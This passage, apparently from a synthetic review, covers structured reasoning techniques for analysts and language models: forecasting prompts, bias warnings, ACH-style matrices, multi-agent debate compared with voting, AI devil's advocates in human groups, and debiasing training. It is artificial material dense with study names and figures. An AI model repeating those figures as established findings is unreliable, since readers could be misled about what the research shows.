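| Ignore initial values and assumptions (against anchoring) | +.001 |
| Avoid favouring round numbers | +.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | +.033 |

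In the main analysis, only the last two changes had statistically significant effects, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found significant benefits from the two instructions about frequency and from an instruction to identify a general principle first. But it didn't account for many forecasts being about the same questions, so it probably overstated how certain those benefits were.

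A null result here does not rule out a modest benefit. The premortem's estimate has a margin of error of about .011, so its true effect could be anything from an improvement of .019 to a deterioration of .003. An improvement of .019 would be valuable, because the models' average scores ranged only from .208 to .227 and always answering 50% scores .25. But the premortem did slightly worse than the plain instruction to reason step by step, which is the fairer comparison. Even if the premortem's small gain is real, it may come from the extra reasoning rather than the technique itself.

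The prompt also differed from a normal premortem by asking the model to imagine both that the event had definitely occurred and that it definitely had not, and to explain each outcome. This is closer to Hirt and Markman's experiment, in which students who explained two possibilities made much the same estimates as students who explained nothing. The prompt also placed the model "one year from now", although every question would resolve within weeks.

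The warnings about bias barely changed the forecasts. Models told to beware of overconfidence gave probabilities an average of 13.7 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. Heuer's premise that knowing about a bias does little to remove it seems to apply to these models too, at least for this bias.

The result for Bayesian reasoning is surprising because Bayes' theorem is the correct way to combine evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues prompted the model to start from a prior probability and update it after each piece of information, but they supplied only the question, so the model had to recall the information itself. They suggest that models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without reasoning well about the probabilities.

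Double-counting could produce this result. Suppose a model recalls five facts that each favour an event by 1.5 to 1, but all five reflect the same trend. Starting from even odds, a model that treats them as independent would reach 88%, whereas the trend alone justifies 60%. If 60% is right, forecasting 88% raises the expected Brier score from .24 to about .32. Forecasts under the Bayesian prompt were indeed the most extreme in the study, averaging 19.9 points from 50%. However, more extreme forecasts are not always less accurate. Step-by-step reasoning also produced more extreme forecasts than the control, and they were slightly more accurate.

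The prompt to propose and evaluate five answers looks the most like ACH, but its poor result is only weak evidence against the technique. On a yes-or-no question, the five candidates are presumably five probabilities for the same event, not rival explanations that evidence could distinguish. Averaging all five might also have worked better than selecting one.

In a second study, the researchers tested 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. One prompt combined base rates, pros and cons, a premortem, alternative scenarios and frequencies, but it did not change the score significantly (−.009). Only one prompt did, again for the worse, by .023. Expert human forecasters wrote that prompt, which asked for the odds of the event given two or three related statements. Like the Bayesian prompt, it required the model to make up several conditional probabilities, and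 an error in any of them could carry through to the final forecast.

All these models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A newer model might handle Bayesian updating well, or might consider base rates without a reminder. The models also worked only from the question, so the experiment could not show whether a technique improves the search for evidence.

### Warnings matched to a bias

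In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched their instructions to four families of bias. They tested three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B). Their measures differ between families, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

| Type of problem | Instruction or change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as anchoring and sunk costs | Think carefully and use only objective facts | Accuracy fell 4.4 points |
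| Choosing between two answers | Ignore the order of presentation | Accuracy fell 1.1 points |
| Ambiguous social situations | Avoid stereotypes and say "Unknown" if unsure | Accuracy rose 5.9 points |
| Survey-style questions | Shuffle the options and say so | Position independence rose 40.5 points |

The large effect in the last row is weak evidence about prompting. Without the intervention, the options stayed in a fixed order such as "get better", "stay the same", "get worse". A model that predicted better living standards regardless of option order would always pick the first option and look biased towards it. Shuffling the options would remove that apparent bias even if the accompanying note had no effect on the model.

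The gain on social questions is real but easy to explain. The instruction was to answer "Unknown" if unsure, and the correct answer to the ambiguous questions was that nobody could tell. Such an instruction is useful when a model tends to guess, but it comes close to supplying the answer.

The other two results are more relevant to structured techniques. Depending on the model, 30% to 66% of choices between two answers had followed the order of presentation, and telling models to ignore the order did not help. The instruction used for the judgement problems, to think carefully and evaluate all options fairly, resembles one that Lord, Lepper and Preston gave some participants. Those participants remained more biased than the ones told to consider the opposite.

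The 4.4-point fall is an average over 30 biases. Huang and colleagues found that the instruction helped with framing, where the wording of a choice affects the decision, but made some errors in financial reasoning worse, including the tendency to undervalue later rewards. "Accuracy" for these problems means agreement with the answer the model gives when the prompt contains nothing to trigger the bias. That answer could be wrong, so a lower score shows less consistency but not necessarily worse judgement.

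### Finding new evidence and rethinking the old

The instructions with the best support changed which evidence the model collected. Under Think-in-Opposites, models proposed different triples and so learned different things about the hidden rule. The premortem, the review for errors and the warnings against bias gave the model no new information about the question, and none reliably improved forecasts. Further reflection may have added little because the models had already got most of what they could from their existing knowledge.

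Some results don't fit this explanation neatly. The agents that Gogleva and colleagues tested usually ran a decisive experiment but failed to work out what it implied, so better searching would not have helped them much. In the number game, by contrast, a result is easy to use because it is a yes or no about one triple. Telling a model to look for contrary evidence will probably help most when the model can easily interpret that evidence.

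Other instructions had large effects even though the evidence stayed the same. Zhang, Jiang and Lu gave two Qwen models a rule for weighing conflicting reports, and the CogBias instruction on what to do under uncertainty improved answers to the social questions. Unlike a request to think carefully, both prompts included a specific rule for reaching an answer. Neither result is strong evidence of better judgement, because the conflicting reports had no correct answer and the rule for the social questions nearly stated the answer.

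The techniques also helped most models in the study by Zhong and colleagues, which gave them fixed facts about finance, outages and accidents. This is the clearest exception, since the task was to find good hypotheses rather than collect evidence. It suggests that techniques that widen the range of ideas can help before a model has settled on one. But the result depends on a judge's preference and on extra computation, so it is weaker than the results from games with a known solution.

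Specific instructions aren't enough by themselves, because the premortem and the Bayesian prompt both gave definite steps. These studies also can't prove that collecting evidence makes the difference, because the number game gave models immediate and truthful feedback, which forecasters do not get, and the studies mostly used different models. A better comparison would use one set of cases, give some models a fixed file while letting others request more documents, and test both groups with and without the same technique.

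For an agency whose model can search documents, the most promising use of a structured instruction is therefore to guide the search. The model could name a finding that would be surprising if its current answer were right, then look for it before concluding. This is closer to the sixth step of ACH and a list of indicators than to filling in a matrix. None of the four studies measured whether ACH or a key assumptions check makes a model more accurate.

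### A matrix for people to inspect

A matrix might still help the person who reads a model's work. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model and a person work on the same set of arguments. The model extracts claims, evidence and objections from documents and links each one to its source passage. To compare rival claims, the system uses a matrix modelled on ACH, with claims as columns and evidence as rows. The model marks whether each item of evidence supports or counts against each claim, and the items that best distinguish between the claims appear first.

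The person can overrule any mark, add evidence or set an item aside to see whether the conclusion changes. The model can propose additions to the argument, but they take effect only if the person accepts them.

In one worked example, an analyst uses five public assessments to examine whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. The matrix shows that most of the evidence, such as reliance on China and limited refining capacity, describes a problem that exists whether the answer is yes or no, so it does little to help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then records the milestones that would settle the question, such as new processing capacity, as indicators to watch.

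Used this way, the matrix partly avoids the problem of unfaithful reasoning, because a reader can check whether a passage supports a claim without knowing how the model reached its conclusion. But the matrix does not show how much weight each item deserves. A lawyer who saw the system said that a supreme court ruling outweighs rulings from lower courts, and an immunologist did not regard papers without peer review as established evidence. A count of supporting and opposing items would not reflect either distinction.

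The evidence that the system helps is limited to guided demonstrations with four professionals, none of them intelligence analysts, and three scenarios written by the researchers. Vink and colleagues did not compare the system with an ordinary chat interface, so they cannot say whether it leads people to better or faster conclusions.

The matrix may also lose some of its value if a model fills it in. UK analysts who completed an ACH matrix themselves became much better at judging which evidence was useful, and people who only read a finished one may not. A consultant in the demonstrations had a similar worry, saying that connecting documents was "also my way of learning to understand those documents".

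## Using one AI model to argue against another

An AI system can run the same model again as a devil's advocate. This takes few resources, but the second run relies on the same training and usually the same evidence as the first, so it may add little.

### From self-critique to debate

In self-critique, a model answers a question and then revises its answer with no new input except a request to check it.

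Other arrangements use several copies of a model, which are separate runs that can reach different answers because a model's word choice is partly random. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Multi-Persona, in which an "angel" argues for an answer, a "devil" argues against it and a judge decides. This is the closest AI equivalent of an assigned devil's advocate.

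In ordinary debate, no copy has a side to defend. The usual procedure is:

1. Several copies, often three, answer the question separately.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes its own answer.
3. The copies repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote among the last answers decides.

Researchers can also run these steps with different models in place of copies.

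Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this form of debate in 2023. They reported significant gains over a single answer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies (summarised in Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026, *Beyond Symmetric Agents*). Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. They also found that debate did no better on school mathematics problems than a vote among the same number of independent answers (summarised in Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*).

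### Self-critique in later experiments

Wunderlich's team tested self-critique on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B answered 64.3% correctly in a single pass of step-by-step reasoning. It scored consistently lower when it criticised and revised its own answers, even though this took more computation.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report much better results in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of a small model each revised their own answer twice and then voted. On GSM-Hard, which consists of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.0% with this method, up from 25.6% for a single answer. This comparison can't show how much the revising contributed, because voting alone would probably have helped.

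In two other versions of the experiment, copies of the model that read one another's reasoning before revising scored 58.8%, while copies that read reasoning about unrelated problems scored 63.2%. Relevant criticism was therefore no better for this model than irrelevant text. Debate also used more than three times as many tokens as private revision.

### Debate against a simple vote

Three copies of a model debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so a fair test compares the debate with a vote among nine independent answers. Such a vote cancels out some random mistakes without any discussion.

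*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote among the first answers of five copies of a model with the result after the same copies had debated for two, three or five further rounds. The vote was at a disadvantage, because even the shortest debate used three times as many answers, but it still scored higher. Averaged over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% with one answer, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with the vote. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

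Much of this advantage came from the arithmetic test, where Qwen scored 99% with the vote and 76% with debate. On the other six tests, Qwen's scores were nearly the same, at 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with debate. Without arithmetic, Llama still scored about two points higher with the vote than with debate.

Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers exactly. They ran 23 open models, most of them small, on 100 questions per task. The table gives average accuracy.

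| Task | One answer | Debate (three copies, three rounds) | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four tasks, but it never clearly beat the vote, which was significantly better on common sense. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, because every copy rereads the others' work. The researchers also had models write biographies, one of the tasks on which Du's team had reported gains. Of the claims that judges could check, 64.6% were accurate when models wrote nine biographies separately, compared with 55.6% after debate.

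A technical fault at first made debate look worse than it was. In five models, the growing transcript filled the context window and left no room for a final answer, and the scoring program counted the blank answers as errors. In one set of comparisons, fixing this reduced debate's deficit against the vote from 1.84 points to 0.06. Earlier studies that did not check for blank answers may have underrated debate for the same reason.

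The best result for debate at equal computing time comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, whose estimates of that time include rereading. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.0% with debate and 68.7% with a vote. Each score is the best from several configurations and has a margin of error of about three points. The researchers could try more configurations for debate, varying both the number of copies and the number of rounds, so debate had more chances of a lucky score.

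A method called mixture-of-agents did slightly better, at 71.4%. Several copies draft answers, other copies each combine all the drafts into a new one, and a last copy writes the final answer. No copy attacks or defends a position, so the advantage, if it is real, comes from combining drafts rather than from arguing.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out. With equal compute, the two methods usually differ by a point or two in either direction. These comparisons used models far weaker than today's best, so stronger models could give different results.

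### Why discussion adds so little

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat each copy as holding a weight for every possible answer and adding 1 to an answer's weight whenever a copy gives it. Suppose a copy starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its probability of answering correctly is 0.6. It then reads five answers, each of which is also right with probability 0.6. On average it adds 3 to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one, and its probability becomes 9/15, which is still 0.6. If $p_t$ is the probability of a correct answer after round $t$, then

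$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{weights after round } t-1] = p_{t-1}$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Individual debates may move towards the truth or away from it, but discussion has no effect on average, and the benefit comes from the vote.

The proof assumes that the copies only count answers, but debate is supposed to make them judge the arguments behind those answers. In the experiments by Choi's team, the copies' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round. But Ferreira and colleagues found that helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one (7.6% of cases against 4.0%), so their models must have gained something from the arguments or from a second attempt. Nearly all of that gain came with the first exchange, and using the same computation to generate more independent answers was at least as useful.

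### How often models abandon correct answers

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, tracked how debate among three copies of a model changed their majority answer to MMLU-Pro questions. In 6,525 debates between copies of open models, discussion overturned 251 correct majorities and corrected 804 wrong ones. This raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points over a vote among the three first answers. But each debate produced twelve answers and the vote needed only three, so the two methods did not use equal compute.

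Models differed greatly in how often they lost a correct majority. Among six Qwen models, the rate ranged from 5% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but Sonnet lost 2.2% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.5%, so how often a model changes its answers is a poor guide to whether the changes will be improvements.

Reasoning before answering did not remove the problem. With gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model set to low effort, debate raised the number of correct majorities by 81, from 1,384 to 1,465 out of 2,000. It corrected 78 wrong majorities and lost 43 correct ones, a net gain of 35. The remaining net gain of 46 came from questions where the copies had no majority either before the debate or after it. A few more independent answers would probably have settled many of those ties too.

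Ties also explain most of debate's advantage in this study over private revision, in which each copy saw only its own earlier answer. Private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when the researchers counted ties as wrong. When they gave ties partial credit, it ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. This may be why Bertalanič and Fortuna, who had a rule for breaking ties, found private revision at least as good as debate.

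The results for individual copies depend heavily on the task as well as the model. MMLU-Hard is a set of difficult questions on subjects such as physics and formal logic.

| Model | Task | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% |
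| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% |

Ministral's 70% is an extreme case, and the set-up may have contributed to it. The researchers cut each copy's reasoning to about 140 tokens before passing it on, so copies may have read arguments without their endings. On these problems Ministral scored 20.7% after debate, compared with 48.3% after private revision.

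Majority opinion influences models much as it influenced the people in Asch's experiments. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic problems, models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among those that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. Following a majority is often sensible, since majorities are usually right, but it makes debate least effective when most of the group starts out wrong.

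Models conform to one another even though, unlike Asch's participants, they don't risk embarrassment by disagreeing. *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models to grade answers, found that when copies disagreed at first, a correct copy gave way to mistaken ones in 35–40% of cases. Reminding models that accuracy matters doesn't seem to help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), researchers told models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but the models abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

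### Assigned opponents

Zhang and colleagues compared five debate methods with a single answer reasoned step by step, using four models and nine tests. No method did significantly better than the single answer in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and test, and Multi-Persona, the method that includes a devil role, did so in none. With GPT-4o-mini, Multi-Persona scored 51.9% on a test of advanced mathematics, compared with 72.9% for the single answer and 75.4% for Du's method, which assigns no roles.

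Multi-Persona corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones, which is the danger George Carver saw in a devil's advocate at the CIA. But the method also replaces the vote with a judge, so the assigned opposition may not fully explain the poor result.

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested much newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Groups of two or three discussed 50 questions about political and social issues. Before each reply, Qian instructed the model to seek common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and stress-test the other position.

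The instruction greatly affected what models wrote. They reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies but only 10–19% of hostile ones. Yet in every type of group, at least 92% of their final choices matched their initial ones. The questions had no correct answers, so keeping an opinion was not necessarily a mistake. But the result resembles the complaint that human role-players hear the objections without changing position.

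Telling copies of one model to oppose each other also produced weak opposition. In two-member groups of copies told to be hostile, 71% of replies still stated a leaning towards agreement. Only 12% stated a leaning towards disagreement, compared with 44% when the members came from different model families.

Playing a role may also make a model less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues gave copies of a model personas such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on the knowledge and school mathematics tasks. Three very different ones lowered it less, and stronger models generally lost less accuracy. None of these personas was a devil's advocate, but the result suggests that a small model may argue less competently when given a role.

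None of these experiments repeats Nemeth's comparison between a sincere dissenter and an assigned advocate who use the same words. That comparison would be easy to run with models. A researcher could show a model the same objection each time, attribute it either to a colleague who believes it or to one assigned to make it, and count how often the model changes its answer. The questions would need known answers so the researcher could tell useful changes from harmful ones.

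### Different models and different evidence

A model with different training may really disagree, which makes it more like an authentic dissenter. Zhang and colleagues report that mixing models improved every debate method they tried it with. In Du's method, drawing each reply at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B gave an average score of 76.7% across nine tests, compared with 74.3% for debates among copies of GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for debates among copies of Llama. But GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% when it worked alone and reasoned step by step once, slightly more than the mixed debates.

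Ferreira and colleagues added the missing control, a vote among answers from the same mixture of models. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Some larger teams did equally well with either method. Differences of opinion made discussion more productive, since mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model. On knowledge questions, some teams of weaker models beat their best member by ten points or more, but voting produced such gains more often than debate.

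Adding a weaker model can also make the result worse. In *SLMJury*, the best mixed panel scored 84.5%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone. An agency that wants a second opinion should therefore pick a different model of similar ability, get its answer before any discussion, and treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely.

Copies of a model share the same training, and in a debate they also share any bias in the question. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, give the example of asking which health risks science has proven for the flavouring MSG, which presupposes that there are some. They argue that when similar models all receive such a question, debate tends to reinforce the presupposition. Their method runs one model several times, adjusting its internal activity towards or away from the question's slant, and combines the results. It matched or beat debate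 among copies with a fraction of the computation. Rewording the question neutrally is simpler, but it requires someone to notice the slant.

Models have more reason to debate when they hold different evidence. Qian cites a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which models debated questions about an article that the judge could not see. The judge was more accurate after reading the debate than when answering directly. Results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no private information. These results agree with the human experiments in which group members held different facts about job candidates. Debate can give the judge a missing fact, which a vote among judges who haven't seen the article cannot do.

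*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examined panels of copies of the same model that received no new evidence. When a panel disagreed with a single reference model, the panel was right in 54%, 50% and 30% of cases on three datasets, so a changed answer was often wrong. The pattern varied with the choice of reference model, so these figures don't measure the effect of debate alone.

### An AI advocate in a human group

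An AI advocate may be more useful to people, who do face social consequences for dissent. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 138 groups of three strangers. Each group chatted online to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew to find the right one.

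In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing how the candidates rated. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or, if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, play devil's advocate for another option. One version messaged the whole group, and the other messaged each member privately. All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups with each version, compared with 15 of 46 without AI.

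This is a large effect from a sound design, but nobody can say how much of it came from the devil's advocate. Most participants saw at least one of its challenges, and nearly all saw summaries too. Groups also had to vote unanimously to count as successful, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping groups to agree, whereas a devil's advocate is meant to challenge agreement. The trial also did not test the advocate in groups that were unanimous and wrong, where it should matter most, because members began with different favourites. A follow-up could give every group the summaries and prompts and add the advocate for only half of the groups.

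In a larger trial, Alsobay and colleagues (2025, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*) asked 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, but not as a devil's advocate. The AI got people to share more information but did not significantly improve their decisions. The two trials also used different models and tasks, so the difference in their results is not good evidence that the devil's advocate caused the better result in the smaller trial.

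*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) added an AI devil's advocate to groups with junior members and interviewed the participants. One junior member felt less isolated, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Nemeth attributes this effect to a human dissenter, and an AI may be able to produce it without anyone having to take the risk of dissenting. The interviews do not show that the groups decided better, and another junior member thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, deciding without the AI would take less energy.

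## Training people and models to reason with less bias

A structured technique, whether a form to fill in or an instruction in a prompt, helps only when somebody remembers to use it. Training is meant to improve judgement without a reminder, but the lesson has to carry over to questions very different from the exercises. The ACH course in the UK trial was training only in a limited sense, because it taught analysts to follow a checklist.

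Psychologists used to be pessimistic about such transfer, but newer experiments are more encouraging. According to Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge's *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), early courses improved reasoning in the subject they covered but often not in others, unless the course was long or people knew they were taking a test.

### An hour of training for forecasters

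In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested courses of no more than an hour in four forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. They randomly assigned volunteers to take a course or not. Each year, the volunteers chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and gave probabilities that they could revise.

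The first year had two courses. The probability course taught people to look for a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases that supplies a base rate. It also covered historical trends, averaging, statistical models and common biases. The scenario course taught people to make their probabilities sum correctly, challenge assumptions, identify the main causes, consider the best and worst cases, and avoid over-correcting for bias. Later courses combined the two.

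The table gives the average Brier scores. Chang and colleagues used the original form of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, so a forecaster who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score .50.

| Tournament | Forecasters (control, trained) | Control | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability course | 152, 119 | .42 | .38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario course | 152, 113 | .42 | .38 | 11% |
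| 2012–13 | 194, 205 | .39 | .34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116, 97 | .34 | .32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131, 102 | .38 | .35 | 7% |

These gains are about 0.3 to 0.6 times the usual standard deviation between forecasters. They were measured on hundreds of real outcomes, far more than in the trials of ACH and devil's advocacy.

The scenario course is especially relevant to structured techniques because it closely resembled the analytic training that intelligence agencies already gave. It also began with a safeguard against a problem Tetlock had found in earlier scenario exercises, where people gave probabilities that added up to more than 1. But the course combined several elements, so its success does not show that challenging assumptions helps by itself.

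The two courses differed greatly in content but produced almost the same gain, so any course might have worked by making people try harder. This possibility remains open because the control group took no substitute course. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending no more time on the task than the control group (3.7 hours a week, against 4.1). They did update their forecasts more often, making 4.27 forecasts per question in the third year, compared with 1.90. In two of the four years, this extra updating statistically accounted for part of the gain. The analysis also excluded anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer, which would exaggerate the benefit of the courses if training discouraged the least committed people from continuing.

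In the last tournament, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in each written explanation. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were the most accurate, though forecasters cited comparison classes in only 580 of 6,714 explanations. This is a correlation, and better forecasters may simply be more inclined to use base rates. Chang and colleagues add that the Iraq assessments contained no discussion of how common nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes were. By their count, about 13% of all countries and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had such weapons. A fairer comparison class would be countries that had already built them once, and its base rate would be much higher. Still, an analyst who started from any of these base rates would have had to say what evidence justified near-certainty.

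Trained forecasters were still more accurate than untrained ones at the end of each nine-month season. The later tournaments provide little evidence of how long the effect of one lesson lasts, because returning forecasters stayed in the same group while the researchers kept revising the course. The training also helped with new political and economic questions, but the task was always to estimate the probability of an event.

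### Games and videos against specific biases

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) describes training aimed directly at biases. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. The video defined three biases, showed them acted out and suggested ways to reduce them. The game led players into biased decisions, then showed them how biased they had been and gave them practice problems.

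In one such problem, a baker uses honey, margarine and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the player should replace only the honey with sugar and bake again. Many people would rather keep the honey and change something else, which cannot show whether the honey mattered.

The first experiment had 243 participants and covered three biases: confirmation bias, the tendency to blame people's character for behaviour that their situation explains, and the belief that one is less biased than others. The second had 238 participants and covered anchoring and two other biases. Everyone answered bias questions before the training and immediately afterwards. Those who took part in the follow-up also answered bias questions 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. The table gives the reduction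 in bias in standard deviations.

| Bias | Game, immediately | Game, at follow-up | Video, immediately | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All three in the first experiment | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| All three in the second experiment | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These effects are large, but neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from repeated practice on similar questions. Practice cannot explain why the game beat the video in the first experiment, because participants were randomly assigned and both groups took the same tests, but the game's extra half hour might.

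People who watched the first video scored higher than the game's players on recognising and naming the biases (69 points out of 100, against 59), yet they showed more bias. This result fits well with Heuer's premise that knowing about a bias does little to remove it. The video may have been less effective because it offered no practice with personal feedback.

To test whether the training also transferred to untaught kinds of question, the researchers measured confirmation bias with six kinds, three of which the game had taught. Immediately after the game, bias had fallen by almost the same amount on the taught and untaught kinds (0.78 and 0.79 standard deviations), and players still showed less bias on both eight weeks later. But all six kinds were short written problems, and participants knew they were in a study of decisions.

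### A business case that nobody connected with the training

Sellier's team used the same game to test whether its effect lasts when nothing reminds people of the game. In one of their ordinary classes, 290 graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, had to decide whether a motor-racing team should start a race despite a risk of engine failure. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without failures. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and no teacher linked it to the game.

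Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. That is a relative reduction of 19%. (The text of the paper gives 29%, which does not match its own percentages.)

The students chose their own training sessions, so they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The comparison group consisted of students who were scheduled to train after the case or who never attended their session. Sellier and colleagues found that the difference between the groups remained after they adjusted for grades and scores on a test of reflective thinking. It was larger among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case (48% against 73%). These students probably differed less from one another, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

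The evidence is weaker on how long the effect lasted. Among students who had trained up to 11 days earlier, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier. The researchers report no significant decline in the effect. But the later group had only 57 students, and their 63% is also not reliably different from the 72% of untrained students who chose to race.

A bigger problem is that withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. They were also less confident in their decisions. Sellier's team showed that this did not account for the training's effect, but people can become more cautious without reporting less confidence. Testing the students on a second case, in which the team ought to race, would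 show whether the game had improved their reasoning or just made them more cautious.

### A short lesson in Bayesian reasoning

In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught analysts a method instead of warning them about biases. Forty-three analysts solved a set of probability problems, took a short lesson and immediately solved a similar set. The lesson used natural sampling trees, which replace percentages with counts and split the counts at each branch, much like the earlier example of 100 troop build-ups. Analysts can then read off the answer without knowing Bayes' theorem.

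After the lesson, the analysts' probabilities were more coherent and closer to the theorem's answers. The share who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. The lesson therefore reduced a fault similar to one that remained common among the UK analysts who used ACH.

Some of this gain may come from practice, because every analyst took the lesson. The experiment also tested them only immediately after the lesson, on problems that supplied all the numbers. It shows that analysts can quickly learn to combine probabilities, but at work they would still have to find the probabilities themselves.

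### Turning an instruction into training

A researcher can train a language model to behave as if a helpful instruction were always in its prompt. The method is called distillation:

1. Run a model with the instruction in its prompt and save its responses.
2. Delete the instruction from the saved prompts and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Fine-tune a model to produce the saved responses from the shortened prompts.

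The model that supplies the responses is the teacher and the one that learns from them is the student, though they can be the same model. If $x$ is the shortened prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the successive pieces of the teacher's response, fine-tuning adjusts the student's internal numbers $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each piece of the response, whether or not the response was right.

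Jhaveri and colleagues distilled Think-in-Opposites, the more widely effective of their two instructions for the number game. They collected 72,000 turns from 1,600 games and kept the games that the teacher had lost. They trained the student only on turns in which the teacher proposed a triple, not on those in which it guessed the rule. They then tested the student on rules that were not in the training data and on the Blicket test. The table shows the percentage of games solved when each model learned from its own responses.

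| Task and model | Ordinary prompt, before training | With the instruction, before training | Ordinary prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, Qwen3-8B | 21 | 36 | 35 |
| Number game, Qwen3-32B | 41 | 61 | 64 |
| Blicket test, Qwen3-8B | 32 | 40 | 34 |
| Blicket test, Qwen3-32B | 57 | 86 | 77 |

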